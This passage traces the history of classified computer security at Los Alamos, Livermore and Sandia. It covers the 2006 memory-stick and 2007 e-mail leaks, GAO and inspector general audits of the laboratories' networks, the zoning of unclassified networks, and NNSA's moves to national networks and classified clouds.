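Progress was slow at first, and the company that took over Los Alamos in June 2006 found the diskless project short of money. The department and NNSA later set a firm deadline of September 30, the end of the fiscal year. On September 25, 2008, the laboratory's director, Michael Anastasio, told Congress that it had converted 94 percent of the classified workstations it was targeting, and that technical limitations had forced a few exceptions, which received extra physical protection (Anastasio 2008, *Testimony of Dr. Michael R. Anastasio*). The percentage covers only the single-user machines that the laboratory had chosen to convert, not all its classified computers.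 By the time of Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Medialess Computing*, weapons engineering had 900 keyboard-and-screen units for 1,566 classified users, and only the computers that controlled machines there still had disks.

The conversion depended on two other projects. Los Alamos extended its classified network to another third of its classified users, because computers without disks need a network connection to work. It also opened a "Super Vault Type Room" in September 2007, where full-time security staff looked after the servers and lent out any remaining disks. Anastasio planned four more by early 2010. By September 2008 the laboratory had closed 34 of its 142 vault-type rooms and had about 3,900 accountable pieces of classified removable media, the disks and drives that it had to track individually.

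The starting point for that last figure is uncertain. Anastasio gave it as nearly 12,000 in June 2006, but laboratory officials told GAO they had cut accountable electronic items from 87,000 to 4,472. The officials may have been counting a broader class of items or starting from an earlier date.

### The memory stick, October 2006

Los Alamos reported 57 incidents that compromised or might have compromised classified information between October 2002 and June 2007, about one a month. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) put 37 of them in the department's most serious category. An incident involving an archivist in one of the laboratory's vault-type rooms did the most to speed up the changes just described.

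Jessica Quintana, 22, worked for a subcontractor and held a Q clearance. For a year, until August 31, 2006, she scanned and indexed old classified documents so that weapon designers could search them electronically. On October 17, 2006, Los Alamos County police searched her home during a drug investigation of another resident and seized three memory sticks. Two days later they found a document with classified markings on one of them, and the laboratory and the FBI were called in. The FBI then found a bag containing 228 sheets of paper, Anastasio told Congress (*Testimony of Michael Anastasio*, 2007).

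The government's eventual count was much larger. It charged that Quintana had taken 1,219 pages and a dozen storage devices, including 1,001 pages and four devices classified as secret, according to an Associated Press story in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education.

The FBI's forensic examination found that someone had plugged the memory stick into a workstation in the vault-type room and sent a large print job to the nearby printer at 2:00 p.m. the same day. The stick was removed on a later date. Quintana said she had fallen behind on a deadline and taken the material home to catch up. Anastasio considered this consistent with the forensic evidence. In May 2007 Quintana pleaded guilty to negligent handling of classified documents, a misdemeanour.

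Friedman's office interviewed more than 80 people to find out why nothing had stopped Quintana. The classified computers in the room were already in racks, much as the diskless project intended. But the racks were unlocked, and nobody had disabled or secured any of the ports that a user could copy files through. A system administrator had also let Quintana and her co-workers open the racks to restart machines. Colleagues were used to seeing them at the open racks, so someone plugging in a memory stick would not have stood out.

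The laboratory had already bought locking racks for its classified computers after another security failure in 2002. At some point managers decided that racks inside vault-type rooms did not need locks, because the computers in them contained no removable classified media. They overlooked the computers' ports, which any user could use to create removable media in a few minutes. Friedman concluded that locked racks would most likely have prevented Quintana from copying the classified files to a memory stick.

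Los Alamos also had a clear warning from its own staff. In March and April 2006, members of a discussion group on diskless computing complained that the laboratory had no common way to control ports. One pointed out that anybody could easily copy files onto a storage device attached to an open port. NNSA's local office received copies of these messages. Some groups had covered their ports with tamper-evident tape and others had disabled them in software, but the laboratory never imposed a single solution.

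The same room contained an unclassified computer with working ports and a connection to the Yellow network and the internet. A user could therefore have carried a secret file across the air gap on a memory stick without leaving the room, and sent it out over the internet.

Quintana could print the pages she removed because administrators had given every user in the room permission to print on the classified network, although her work required only scanning and indexing. Co-workers told investigators that the room was too noisy for them to hear the printer. The government also faulted the laboratory for having no physical checks to stop material from leaving.

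Supervision was weak at several levels. Quintana's escorts were supposed to keep her within sight and hearing at all times but did not. The network's security officer was responsible for about 150 users spread over 22 square miles. That officer had delegated nearly all the work and did not know that the scanning project existed. Friedman's staff asked how many security officers also administered the systems they were meant to check, and the partial responses suggested that 62 percent could be supervising their own work. The local federal office had the equivalent of one and a half people to review the contractor's systems, and they read security plans but did not visit the rooms. The department's independent inspectors had not examined the classified systems for about four years.

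A disabled port should have stopped the memory stick, with a locked rack as the backup. A rule that let people print only if their work required it should have stopped the printed pages, with a bag search at the door as the second control. Los Alamos already had the technology for all of these measures. Friedman named Quintana's deliberate violations as the apparent root cause. Anastasio agreed, but told Congress that this was "only part of the story".

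The laboratory then quickly and physically disabled more than 5,800 USB ports and 1,400 FireWire ports, a faster type of connection, in some cases by gluing them shut. By late January 2007 federal auditors had checked every vault and vault-type room and found that all met the new requirements for ports. Guards increased random searches of employees from about ten a day to more than 100, and later to more than 200. Anastasio disciplined or formally counselled 24 employees. Arms Control Wonk's *So Long, Linton* (2007) recorded that Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman had already dismissed NNSA's head, Linton Brooks, citing security lapses.

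Quintana removed the material shortly after the laboratory changed operators, so the government penalised both. In July 2007 NNSA proposed a penalty of $3 million for the University of California, which had run Los Alamos until the end of May 2006, and $300,000 for its successor, Los Alamos National Security, LLC. Government Technology reported that the larger sum was the highest the department had ever assessed. The university objected that Quintana was a subcontractor's employee and that the breach came after its contract had ended. NNSA replied that she had exploited weaknesses in controls the university had set up. NNSA (2007) announced that the university settled in December for $2.8 million and accepted responsibility for the violations.

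The Daily Nexus, a student newspaper, reported that the government had dropped the smaller fine, but another student newspaper, The UCSD Guardian, reported that the company had paid it. Anastasio's 2008 testimony supports the Guardian's report, since he told Congress that the incident had resulted in a $300,000 fine. Bodman also ordered the company to complete 14 corrective actions, including formal approval of its classified and unclassified computer systems.

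### The e-mail, January 2007

While Los Alamos was still disabling ports, classified information leaked by e-mail. On January 19, 2007, Harold Smith, a consultant to the board of Los Alamos National Security and a former Pentagon adviser on atomic weapons, e-mailed highly classified information from his laptop to at least two board members. They forwarded it to at least three more before anyone raised the alarm, according to TIME's *Anger Over Nuclear Secrets Leak*. The message, sent over unsecured networks, concerned the characteristics of nuclear material used in weapons, according to a later letter from two members of Congress reported in UPI's *Security breach at Los Alamos* (2007).

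The department rated the incident IMI-1, the highest of the four levels on its "impact measurement index". GAO defines that level as events that pose the most serious threats to national security interests or critical department assets. The rating reflects how much harm the information could do, and is not evidence that an adversary obtained it. TIME reported that the weapons data did not appear to have reached an enemy, but that copies might remain on servers it had passed through.

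A security team from Livermore recovered the laptops, and NNSA had them wiped. Technicians also reportedly purged University of California servers that might have relayed the message. No one can be certain that such a clean-up is complete, because an e-mail leaves copies on machines that neither the sender nor the government controls. With disks, the laboratory could at least check for missing ones by comparing serial numbers against a list.

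Congress learned about the incident months later. Anastasio did not mention the e-mail when he testified about the memory stick on January 30, 11 days after it was sent. Bodman and other senior officials also appeared before Congress that winter and spring without mentioning it. In June, John Dingell and Bart Stupak, who led the House committee and subcommittee investigating Los Alamos, wrote to Bodman demanding an explanation. They called the silence "unacceptable", the Associated Press reported in *Lawmakers say Los Alamos contractors officials breached security*, published by Fox News.

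Richardson had ordered e-mail scanning in 1999 to catch this kind of leak, but it had not prevented the earlier e-mails from Los Alamos employees, 17 of them by POGO's count. It was even less suited to Smith's message. He was writing from a laptop to board members, most of whom worked for other organisations, so the message may never have passed through the laboratory's mail system, where it could be scanned. Locked racks and diskless workstations were no help if he was writing from memory or from his own notes.

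Classification review should have stopped the e-mail. Smith needed either to write the text on a classified computer or to have a derivative classifier check it before he put it on an unclassified one. At least two board members forwarded the e-mail, though they too had a duty to recognise classified information.

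## 2008 and 2009: what government auditors found on the Los Alamos networks

After the memory-stick case of 2006, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked GAO to examine how well Los Alamos protected its networks. GAO published two audits, GAO-08-1001 in September 2008 on the main unclassified network and GAO-10-28 in October 2009 on the classified one. For each audit, the auditors read the laboratory's policies, interviewed officials and ran their own tests for vulnerabilities. They examined all the main controls, including some that nobody was known to have exploited, whereas an incident usually exposes only the controls that failed.

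### The unclassified network, 2008

The first audit covered the protected tier, the Yellow network. GAO counted over 13,000 users and more than 25,000 devices on it, not including servers, printers and scanners. Los Alamos wrote in its security plan that the network had anywhere from 25,000 to 35,000 systems on a given day, which suggested that the laboratory did not know exactly what it had to protect. From fiscal year 2001 to 2007, it spent about $51.4 million on protecting the network, and annual spending rose from $2.3 million to $9.1 million.

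The laboratory defended the edge of this network fairly well. Officials said the firewalls and other filters turned away more than 10 million probes a month in 2007, and the laboratory had a system for detecting intrusions. Users needed a token card, a personal identification number and a code that worked only once to log on. Employees who missed the annual computer security course lost the use of their badges. Most of the technical weaknesses the auditors found were inside the network, past the logon.

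The token protected only the initial logon. A user could then create a separate, simple password for shared files and e-mail. Anyone already on the network who guessed that password could read the user's files and e-mail without the token.

Staff also shared default account names and passwords for managing some network devices, and the laboratory sent unencrypted management commands to key internal firewalls and switches. In 1999 Los Alamos had defined the boundary between its open and protected segments in the settings of such devices. If that design was still in use, an intruder who captured an administrator's password might have been able to change the boundary instead of breaking through it. The laboratory used Kerberos, a common system that lets a program and a server prove their identities to each other with secret keys, but its version used a weak, outdated encryption algorithm.

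Los Alamos frequently scanned the network for known vulnerabilities, but it left out sensitive applications such as databases. It also did not run "authenticated" scans, in which the scanning software logs on as a user would. An unauthenticated scan shows roughly what someone without an account could find, so the laboratory learned little about what its own users could exploit. It had good automated tools for installing software fixes, but had missed a critical fix for an operating system. Its e-mail system also accepted types of attachment that could install malicious software.

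GAO also found physical weaknesses, including inadequate fencing, lax control of vehicles and unsecured buildings that held network equipment and had signs visible from the street indicating what was inside. The laboratory also poorly controlled access to a telecommunications room and a utility room that supplied cooling to sensitive equipment, but it corrected both problems before the auditors' visits ended. It did not change its approach to vehicles. The former chief of security said that checking every car was infeasible and that the laboratory accepted the risk.

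### Foreign nationals and remote access

In May 2008, 688 foreign nationals from 64 countries had access to the unclassified network. Of these, 301 came from countries that the Department of Energy (DOE) classed as sensitive because of concerns about national security, nuclear proliferation or terrorism. About 150 of the 688, or 22 percent, came from China. Los Alamos counted anyone who was not a US citizen as a foreign national, so the total included immigrants on the permanent staff as well as visitors and postdoctoral researchers.

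Some foreign nationals could also log on from outside the laboratory. GAO gave no figure for remote access, but called the number of people from sensitive countries who had it "significant". From January 2004, a division that wanted remote access for a foreign national had to submit a written justification, which managers at three levels could approve or reject. Los Alamos said the share of foreign nationals with remote access had fallen steadily over five years. Its chief information officer told the auditors that the risk had reached an unacceptable level before the laboratory cut the numbers.

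Officials disagreed about how much access foreign nationals should have to the network. The former chief of security thought giving them any access was a "bad idea", and NNSA's deputy chief of information security wanted them to work in a tightly controlled environment, with rare exceptions. Other Los Alamos officials regarded access as "a given", because the laboratory recruited much of its technical staff from postdoctoral researchers and some of the foreign scientists had skills that were hard to find in the United States.

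Both sides had a point, and the network's design made their disagreement worse. The protected network was the default place for unclassified computers, so someone hired for open research could end up on the same network as export-controlled data and unclassified controlled nuclear information. The laboratory had added ten firewalls to divide the network into segments, but a firewall between segments does little when the people it should keep out work on both sides. DOE's inspectors had complained that foreign nationals were "scattered across the (unclassified) network and cannot be controlled by firewalls".

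### The classified network, 2009

For the second audit, GAO examined five systems connected to the classified network that it chose because they were critical to nuclear weapons work. The sample was not random, so the results cannot show how common each weakness was across the network. The whole network had more than 3,900 computers and other devices and about 3,800 users. It could hold Secret Restricted Data in 15 of the numbered Sigma categories, but not Top Secret or Sigma 14 material. It could also hold less sensitive information, even public documents, but the laboratory protected everything on it as Secret Restricted Data.

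Los Alamos spent about $433 million operating and supporting this network from fiscal year 2001 to fiscal year 2008, in constant 2009 dollars. About $322 million went to supercomputing, including the purchase of Roadrunner, and $48 million to extending the network. The core security programme received $45 million, about a tenth of the total. A year earlier, the laboratory had told the auditors that it spent $87.7 million protecting and maintaining the classified network up to 2007, so the two security figures must cover different spending.

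The specific examples are in a classified report from July 2009. In public, GAO described the weaknesses only by type:

- The laboratory did not always manage passwords securely, so a malicious insider might guess a colleague's.
- It gave users more access than their duties required, and set up systems with unnecessary capabilities and services.
- Its encryption did not always comply with NNSA policy.
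- It logged some events, such as successful and failed logons, but missed others.
- It did not effectively deal with certain software vulnerabilities.

The auditors did not list physical protection among the controls they tested on this network.

The excess access meant that users might reach classified data they did not need. This was harder to detect because Los Alamos did not mark the classification level of individual documents on the network or keep an inventory of them. It therefore did not know how many classified documents the network held, what types they were, or whether unauthorised people had opened them. Paper documents in a safe would normally have been marked. On the network, the laboratory instead treated everything as Secret Restricted Data, which kept out people without the right clearance but did not show which cleared users needed a particular file.

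The laboratory's own tests had missed many of the vulnerabilities that GAO found in its tests. The laboratory's certification testing had found 104 weaknesses on the five systems, but the laboratory had not yet written plans to correct them. All 176 people with special privileges on these systems had taken the annual awareness course, but the laboratory did not require its system administrators to take specialised security training.

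Part of the cause was that each operating division secured its own computers on the classified network, and the central cyber security office had no authority to make divisions follow the laboratory's policies. A division that followed the policies could therefore be sharing the network with others that didn't.

### Cleared users on a shared network

GAO accepted that Los Alamos had taken steps to isolate the classified network from outside, but warned that a "knowledgeable insider" could exploit the remaining weaknesses. Isolating a network from the internet does not limit what account holders can reach inside it. Enforcing need-to-know among them depends on passwords, file permissions and logs, all of which can be weak even when the network is well isolated.

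Suppose a metallurgist with a Q clearance needs one table of material properties. To save time, an administrator gives the metallurgist's account permission to read a whole project directory, which also contains the dimensions of a warhead. No firewall or air gap separates the metallurgist from those files, and opening them does not look like an intrusion. If the system records only logons, the log shows that an authorised employee logged on, but not which files they opened. If the metallurgist logged on with a colleague's guessed password, the logon is recorded under the colleague's name. Each step corresponds to a type of weakness that the auditors reported at Los Alamos, though the public findings do not establish that this happened there.

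Bell and LaPadula address this problem in their model with subject compartments. An air gap separates networks by sensitivity, but compartments have to be enforced inside a network by someone who knows what each file contains and who needs it. That would be difficult for a laboratory without markings or an inventory.

The laboratory's move to diskless computing made these internal controls more important because it put more and more information on the shared network. A mistake in a server's permissions can expose a file to hundreds of accounts at once, whereas a disk locked in a safe is available only to people who can open it. Removing the disks was still sensible, partly because a server can record every access, which a safe cannot do. But the laboratory gained that advantage only if it set permissions narrowly and kept full logs, and the auditors found problems with both.

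Both public reports describe the networks as they were between 2007 and 2009, and neither identifies anyone who used these weaknesses to steal information. That is only limited reassurance, because incomplete logs make a theft harder to detect.

### The replies, and what happened to the recommendations

NNSA broadly accepted both audits. In an August 2008 letter that GAO printed with the first report, NNSA's principal deputy administrator, William Ostendorff, agreed that Los Alamos had taken steps to protect sensitive information and had more to do. The reply to the second audit, written in October 2009 by associate administrator Michael Kane, was more defensive. Kane wrote that NNSA and the laboratory had already identified many of the weaknesses, and he asked GAO to acknowledge the improvement. GAO declined to credit fixes it had not tested.

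The improvement Kane had in mind came largely from Bodman's 2007 order. In January 2009 NNSA's local office certified that the laboratory had completed every action in the order. GAO, then in the middle of its audit, still found significant weaknesses. The auditors also worried that progress would fade once the order and its threat of fines ended.

The laboratory blamed some of its problems on underfunding. In September 2006 the directors of all three weapons laboratories warned NNSA that proposed cuts to cyber security would create an unacceptable risk. Los Alamos asked for $27 million for cyber security on both its networks in fiscal year 2008 and received $18 million. It said that underfunding would limit its ability to install software fixes and to introduce two-factor authentication, which requires something like a token as well as a secret to log on. NNSA told GAO that the laboratory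 had neither justified its requests nor based them on well-defined assessments of threats and risks. The auditors faulted both the laboratory and NNSA for lacking a systematic way to link budgets to risk. Underfunding does not explain all of the problems, since administrators can narrow a user's permissions without buying new equipment.

Federal oversight was also understaffed. In February 2009, NNSA's local office had the equivalent of two full-time people to oversee cyber security at Los Alamos. NNSA officials thought it needed four, while the office's manager thought two were enough. A later staffing review supported the officials' view, and NNSA paid for three contractors to help.

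GAO has closed all 11 of its public recommendations from 2008 as implemented. In the most visible change, Los Alamos moved foreign nationals to a separate network called the Open Collaborative Enclave. They could still apply for remote access, but only to the enclave. The move dealt with the original problem better than more firewalls would have, because it separated the users as well as the machines. The auditors closed the recommendation on foreign nationals after reviewing the laboratory's policies and procedures, and did not report testing the enclave.

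The 14 public recommendations from 2009 are also closed, but closing them took longer. GAO did not confirm until fiscal year 2014 that Los Alamos had policies for marking and inventorying the files on its classified network, although the laboratory may have adopted them earlier. The public record does not show what became of the more technical recommendations, 41 in a restricted report on the unclassified network and 21 in the classified report.

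### The 2013 review

*Management of Los Alamos National Laboratory's Cyber Security Program*, a 2013 audit by the Department of Energy's inspector general, provides a partial check on these closures. The auditors reviewed one unclassified system and seven "national security systems", a legal category that includes systems holding classified information. They confirmed some progress since the memory-stick case. Los Alamos had removed or disabled the data ports on machines containing classified information, and had separated security duties that the same person should not hold.

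The auditors scanned four of the national security systems and still found 5 critical and 15 high-risk weaknesses, some of which the laboratory could have fixed with software available since 2008. The laboratory's own rules called for blocking a system if staff had not dealt with a critical weakness within 24 hours or a high-risk one within five days. Only one of the weaknesses had an approved exception.

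The laboratory was also testing far fewer controls than federal standards required. Three of the systems, including two national security systems, were due for reapproval, and NNSA's local office had let Los Alamos test only 41 of the 263 required controls for them. Some of the tests did not check what they were supposed to. One was meant to check controls over removable media, which Quintana had used to take classified files, but the laboratory recorded that the system did not accept incoming e-mail and marked the control as passed.

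Risk assessments were also flawed because they considered threats one at a time. A guessable password, excessive permissions and an incomplete log may each look tolerable alone, but together they could let an insider read another project's files under someone else's name. The laboratory also kept some assessments made with software it had stopped using after outside evaluators found fault with it.

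The DOE Office of Inspector General also found that Los Alamos still did not require authenticated scans, a gap GAO had reported on the unclassified network in 2008. GAO had closed its recommendation on testing that network after NNSA's local office certified the work in December 2008. The inspector general later faulted that office for weak oversight. A closed recommendation is therefore fairly good evidence that the laboratory wrote a policy or completed an agreed action, but weaker evidence that the control worked years later. NNSA agreed with the findings and promised corrections.

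Outsiders cannot easily tell how much has changed since then. The DOE Office of Inspector General completed another audit, *Management of the Los Alamos National Laboratory’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2023), but the department withheld it from the public because it contains controlled unclassified information.

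## 2009 to today: the zones at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia

All three laboratories wanted outside collaborators to use their unclassified computers, which also held information that most collaborators were not allowed to see. This problem had led Los Alamos to move its foreign nationals to a separate network. Livermore split its unclassified supercomputing centre in two, and Sandia drew up plans for an extra network. NNSA, by contrast, connected the sites' classified networks to each other, and it has since begun moving classified work to commercial cloud services.

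### Los Alamos

When Mohd-Yusof described the Los Alamos networks in April 2011, about 18 months after GAO's second audit, Red was cut off from the others and Yellow, behind its firewall, was still the default. Foreign nationals could use Yellow only with special approval, whether on site or remotely.

Outside partners could log on to Turquoise over the internet through a proxy, a machine that relays traffic between the user and the network. They did not need a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that connects a distant computer almost as if it were inside the laboratory. Because this made access easier, Los Alamos kept export-controlled material off Turquoise and gave the network separate file systems, so a collaborator who broke into someone else's Turquoise account would not have found that person's Yellow files there.

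By Mohd-Yusof's figures, the Turquoise clusters had about 95 percent of the laboratory's 310 teraflops of unclassified computing power (a teraflop is a trillion calculations per second). The classified machines had about eight times as much computing power as all the unclassified ones. Programs that were unclassified but export-controlled could run only on a few small Yellow clusters.

The name of Turquoise's newer Restricted Enclave suggests that it holds some of the material excluded in 2011, but Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's October 2025 instructions for its staff do not list what material is allowed there. According to those instructions, users can reach the Collaborative Enclave from anywhere through the gateway Mohd-Yusof named in 2011, using a code from a hardware token. Livermore staff connect to the Restricted Enclave directly from a machine in Livermore's Restricted Zone.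 They used to go through a separate Los Alamos gateway, which has been retired.

For this direct login, a Livermore user presents a Kerberos ticket, a temporary credential that Livermore issues, so Los Alamos relies on Livermore to verify the user's identity. This saves users a second logon, but an intruder who took over a Livermore session could also log in to Los Alamos if the victim had an account there.

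### Livermore's split

While Livermore's unclassified supercomputers were still on its yellow network, staff could open the machines' file systems from their desktops as if the files were stored locally. This convenience made the supercomputers poorly suited to outside users. The planned open campus would bring in more outsiders, including citizens of countries that the Department of Energy classes as sensitive.

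In a bulletin that appears to date from 2010, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory announced that it would move all these machines from the yellow network to an independent "enclave". Most would go into a Collaboration Zone, and a few smaller ones into a Restricted Zone for people whose work required more security. An Infrastructure Zone would hold the storage that both groups shared.

Livermore first cut the desktops' direct access to the file systems. It scheduled a 24-hour shutdown of all the unclassified machines for the end of August, during which it would move the restricted users' personal directories into the Restricted Zone. It would then lock those users' archives. It would admit new collaborators from sensitive countries to the Collaboration Zone only after these steps, in October.

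Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory set access to old files according to who owned them, whatever the files contained. In a follow-up bulletin, it told anyone with a Restricted Zone account that they would be able to reach their archive only from restricted machines and could no longer share archived files with a group. A restricted user who ran a large unclassified simulation in the Collaboration Zone had to save the output in shared temporary storage, log on to a restricted machine and archive it from there. This was awkward, but it meant Livermore did not have to review every archived file before outsiders arrived.

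Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory now publishes what each zone may hold:

- The Collaboration Zone may hold export-controlled information and most controlled unclassified information, but not UCNI or NNPI, the nuclear facility and naval reactor information described earlier.
- The Restricted Zone may hold any of these, including UCNI and NNPI, but nothing classified.
- The Secure Computing Facility may hold information up to Secret Restricted Data, including two of the numbered Sigma categories, 15 and 18.

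Livermore calls its two unclassified zones together the Open Computing Facility, where "open" means only unclassified. The Collaboration Zone has looser rules than Turquoise had in 2011, because it accepts export-controlled files. Since the zone was set up partly for foreign nationals, its boundary cannot keep those files from people who may not legally see them, so file permissions have to.

### Who can connect to what

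Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Accessing the Collaboration and Restricted Zones* contains the rules for moving between the unclassified zones. Each token generates single-use codes.

| Connecting from | To a Collaboration Zone machine | To a Restricted Zone machine |
|---|---|---|
| The internet | Token code | VPN, then a PIN and a code from a Restricted Zone token |
| A Livermore desktop | Token code | PIN and a code from a Restricted Zone token |
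| A Collaboration Zone machine | Token code or stored key | Not permitted |
| A Restricted Zone machine | Token code or stored key | Token code or stored key |

The main protection, shown in the third row, is that an outsider who takes over a collaborator's account cannot use it to log on to a restricted machine or reach the laboratory's internal business services. As a small exception, users can open web pages on a Restricted Zone server from the Collaboration Zone if they enter codes from the restricted token twice.

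The stored keys, files that let a user log on without typing a code, are a weaker point. Livermore does not accept them for logins from the internet but does accept them within each zone, so an intruder who found a user's key could move between machines in that zone without the token. GAO criticised a similar way around the token at Los Alamos in 2008.

The rules do much less to stop information from leaving the Restricted Zone. Restricted users can log on to collaboration machines, and such a connection can usually carry files as well. Under Bell and LaPadula's model, a program that had read restricted files could not write to the less sensitive zone. Livermore allows the connection and relies on users to know what they are sending.

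The clearest case is a shared software directory called /collab/usr/gapps. Restricted machines can write to it, while collaboration machines can only read and run its contents. A team that develops a simulation program in the Restricted Zone can install it once and let outside partners use it. Because the partners cannot change the program, an intruder among them cannot plant malicious code in it for restricted users to run.

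But anything a restricted user puts in that directory also becomes available on the less sensitive side. Suppose an engineer installs a program by copying its whole project folder, which includes a test case with the floor plan of a nuclear facility. Even if the program is harmless, the floor plan could be UCNI, and collaborators could read it as soon as it was copied unless the engineer had restricted the file's permissions. The user has to check the source code, documentation and sample data before copying them. Livermore's access rules do not mention a second reviewer.

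Users at Los Alamos had the same responsibility when they relabelled files for Machine C, but a mistake there could have done much more harm. Both of Livermore's zones are unclassified, so a mistake with the shared directory should not release a weapon design unless someone had already put classified information in the wrong place.

Livermore's public pages are not entirely consistent about what "sensitive" means. The list of permitted contents allows export-controlled information in the Collaboration Zone, but the access rules specify "No sensitive content" for that zone's personal directories, archive and large file systems. "Sensitive" may refer here only to UCNI and NNPI. If it also covers export-controlled information, users would have almost nowhere in the zone to keep such files.

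The zones have become more separate since the split. In the original design, they shared the large file systems used for temporary data, and users moved files between zones through them. Now each zone has its own file systems, although one restricted machine still connects to the Collaboration Zone's "for convenience".

The Secure Computing Facility is physically isolated from both unclassified zones. Users need a connection to the classified network, which some do not have in their own offices, so Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory provides shared offices with workstations for both classified and unclassified networks. The networks remain separate, but a person using both can remember, copy down or carry information from one to the other. Both kinds of network were also accessible from the room where Jessica Quintana worked at Los Alamos.

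### Sandia

Sandia's chief information officer had already started a project in 1999 to reduce the risk from outsiders on the Sandia Restricted Network, especially foreign visitors and others whose backgrounds the laboratory could not verify. In 2002, Gomez and Gossage set out the requirements for a separate network.

They described several weaknesses in the existing arrangement. Sandia put outsiders into broad groups, so people on unrelated projects could reach one another's computers. The network filters could not identify who was using a machine. An outsider with permission to use one server might be able to use it to reach others on the restricted network. Sandia kept no log of what the filters had allowed and no central record of all the filters. The arrangement could handle a few hundred people "with difficulty".

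The new design mainly changed what users could reach by default. An ordinary user of the restricted network could reach everything on it that did not have its own access controls. On the proposed Sandia Extended Network, an outsider could reach only what Sandia had authorised for that person or their group. Firewalls would separate the two networks. The designers planned for about 500 outsiders, with room for 5,000, and insisted that none ever be given general access, even as an exception. Such exceptions would gradually have recreated the arrangement they were trying to replace.

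For this plan, Gomez and Gossage assumed that outsiders working on site would break the rules only by accident. Otherwise, they wrote, Sandia would have to control physical access "in a much more ironclad manner". That assumption is a weak basis for a network meant for people the laboratory knew little about. A visitor with bad intentions could look for a network socket in the wrong room, and the design relied on scans and tests to detect this.

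Sandia may not have built the network in this form. Rarick's 2007 machine counts cover only the three networks named earlier, and the restricted network had about nine times as many machines as the open one.

More than a fifth of Sandia's classified computers were not on any network. An intruder cannot reach such a machine remotely, and a colleague on another project cannot browse its files. But its users can move data on or off only by printing it or using portable media, which is how Lee and Quintana took information out of Los Alamos. Meanwhile, the number of users on Sandia's classified network grew by over 21 percent between fiscal years 2005 and 2006.

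### The classified tier as a national network

The classified networks at the three laboratories are part of a larger system run for NNSA. In 2000, after Congress told the agency to find better ways to protect the weapons complex's computers, NNSA began work on what became the Enterprise Secure Network. It was supposed to replace an older classified network, SecureNet, and carry all classified traffic between sites, including data from the supercomputers.

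In April 2008, NNSA unveiled the network as a way to make connections between its sites more secure (NNSA, 2008). The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Management of the National Nuclear Security Administration's Classified Enterprise Secure Network* (2009) found that no site was yet using the network as intended, to send classified data to other sites, when auditors finished their fieldwork. It became fully operational three years late, shortly before the report came out in September 2009. An NNSA official had put the cost at about $60 million, but the auditors counted at least $153 million.

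It also lacked the capacity for supercomputer traffic, so NNSA had to keep separate classified networks. The project's management plan had warned that separate networks would weaken security by adding complexity and making it harder to share information safely. NNSA accepted the auditors' recommendations but disputed some of their conclusions.

The supercomputers need a lot of network capacity. Martinez and colleagues described in 2020 how a Los Alamos user might transfer more than 100 terabytes of sensitive data from another national laboratory within days. The transfer needed a dedicated fibre line with an encryptor at each end, and the infrastructure cost over $1 million a year. The first encryptor scrambles the data before it leaves the site, and the second unscrambles it on arrival. Someone who tapped the line could see how much data was passing but could not read it. At 10 gigabits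 a second, the speed of the laboratories' simulation network in 2007, 100 terabytes would take about 22 hours even if the line ran at full speed throughout.

By 2011 the Enterprise Secure Network served 20 sites. *The NNSA Enterprise Secure Network* (Brown, 2011) lists the three laboratories, weapons factories in Texas, Missouri and Tennessee, the White House science office and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. Each main site had its own installation of standard equipment, so local users could keep working if the links to other sites failed. Users logged on with two factors, and a central team watched for intrusions. A planned upgrade would manage all users' identities centrally and send a copy of the user directory to each site. This would make it easier to close an account everywhere at once, but would also let a mistake in one place spread to every site.

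British users could not log on to the American sites. They could only collect files from a gateway, after a derivative classifier had reviewed them, and staff carried data between the gateway and British systems on portable media. NNSA was also about to open a gateway to SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for information up to Secret. That gateway would handle e-mail, files and web pages.

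The laboratories now use two main classified networks. According to the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the Enterprise Secure Network carries information up to Secret Restricted Data. A separate National Security Network carries Secret National Security Information and connects to SIPRNet. Keeping Restricted Data off the second network makes sense because many more people outside the weapons programme use SIPRNet. The older SecureNet survives at least in name, since Livermore's October 2025 instructions still specify it for large file transfers between the laboratories' classified machines.

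NNSA also says it is moving towards "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks each request for data instead of trusting anyone who has already logged on. That would address the problem GAO found at Los Alamos in 2009, where cleared users could reach files they did not need. Zero trust is expensive. NNSA has asked for $935 million for information technology and cybersecurity in 2027, up from $688 million in 2026, but that request covers much more than zero trust and does not show that need-to-know controls now work.

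### The accounts for DOGE staff

In April 2025 two people told reporters that Luke Farritor and Adam Ramada, members of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), had held accounts on the Enterprise Secure Network and SIPRNet for at least two weeks. The sources had access to both networks and had seen both names in the networks' directories, according to NPR's *DOGE employees gain accounts on classified networks holding nuclear secrets* (2025).

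A Department of Energy spokesperson first called the report false and said that no DOGE staff had accessed the systems. That evening the spokesperson confirmed that the accounts existed, as reported, but said they "were never activated and have never been accessed". The report did not claim that either man had read anything, and there is no public evidence that either did.

Even with active accounts, the two men could have opened weapon files only from a terminal in a secure room, and the networks are supposed to limit files to people who need them. One of NPR's sources called the accounts a "toehold" from which the men could ask for Secret information. The department said both men had left in February, yet their names were still in the directories in April. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had said in February that DOGE staff did not have security clearances. The department did not explain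 why anyone had created the accounts.

### Classified clouds and remote access

NNSA is now moving much of this classified work into shared clouds. Sandia National Laboratories (2024) announced that NNSA had chosen it to design, build and run the NNSA Secret Cloud Network, which would provide e-mail and collaboration tools to everyone on the classified network. The project appears to have led to the Microsoft service described in *Sandia honored with NNSA CIO awards* (Stern, 2025). That service runs on the National Security Network, so it is not meant for Secret Restricted Data.

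Weapon information is moving to a different cloud. NNSA (2026) announced in June that it had set up a cloud environment for Secret Restricted Data with Amazon Web Services. It is the first cloud authorised for such material across the agency. NNSA plans to use it for weapon engineering, simulation and data analysis, and for part of the government's programme to apply AI to science. NNSA did not say in the announcement where the servers are or whose staff administer them, and both are important for judging the risk from insiders.

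NNSA's chief information officer, James Wolff, told an online conference in June 2025 that the agency wanted engineers at different sites to work on the same model instead of sending pieces back and forth, MeriTalk reported. This should mean fewer transfers that could go wrong and fewer stray copies. It also makes permissions more important, as diskless computing did at Los Alamos, but across every site. NNSA also built an unclassified engineering environment so that staff could move between it and the classified one. A later section explains how files move between the two.

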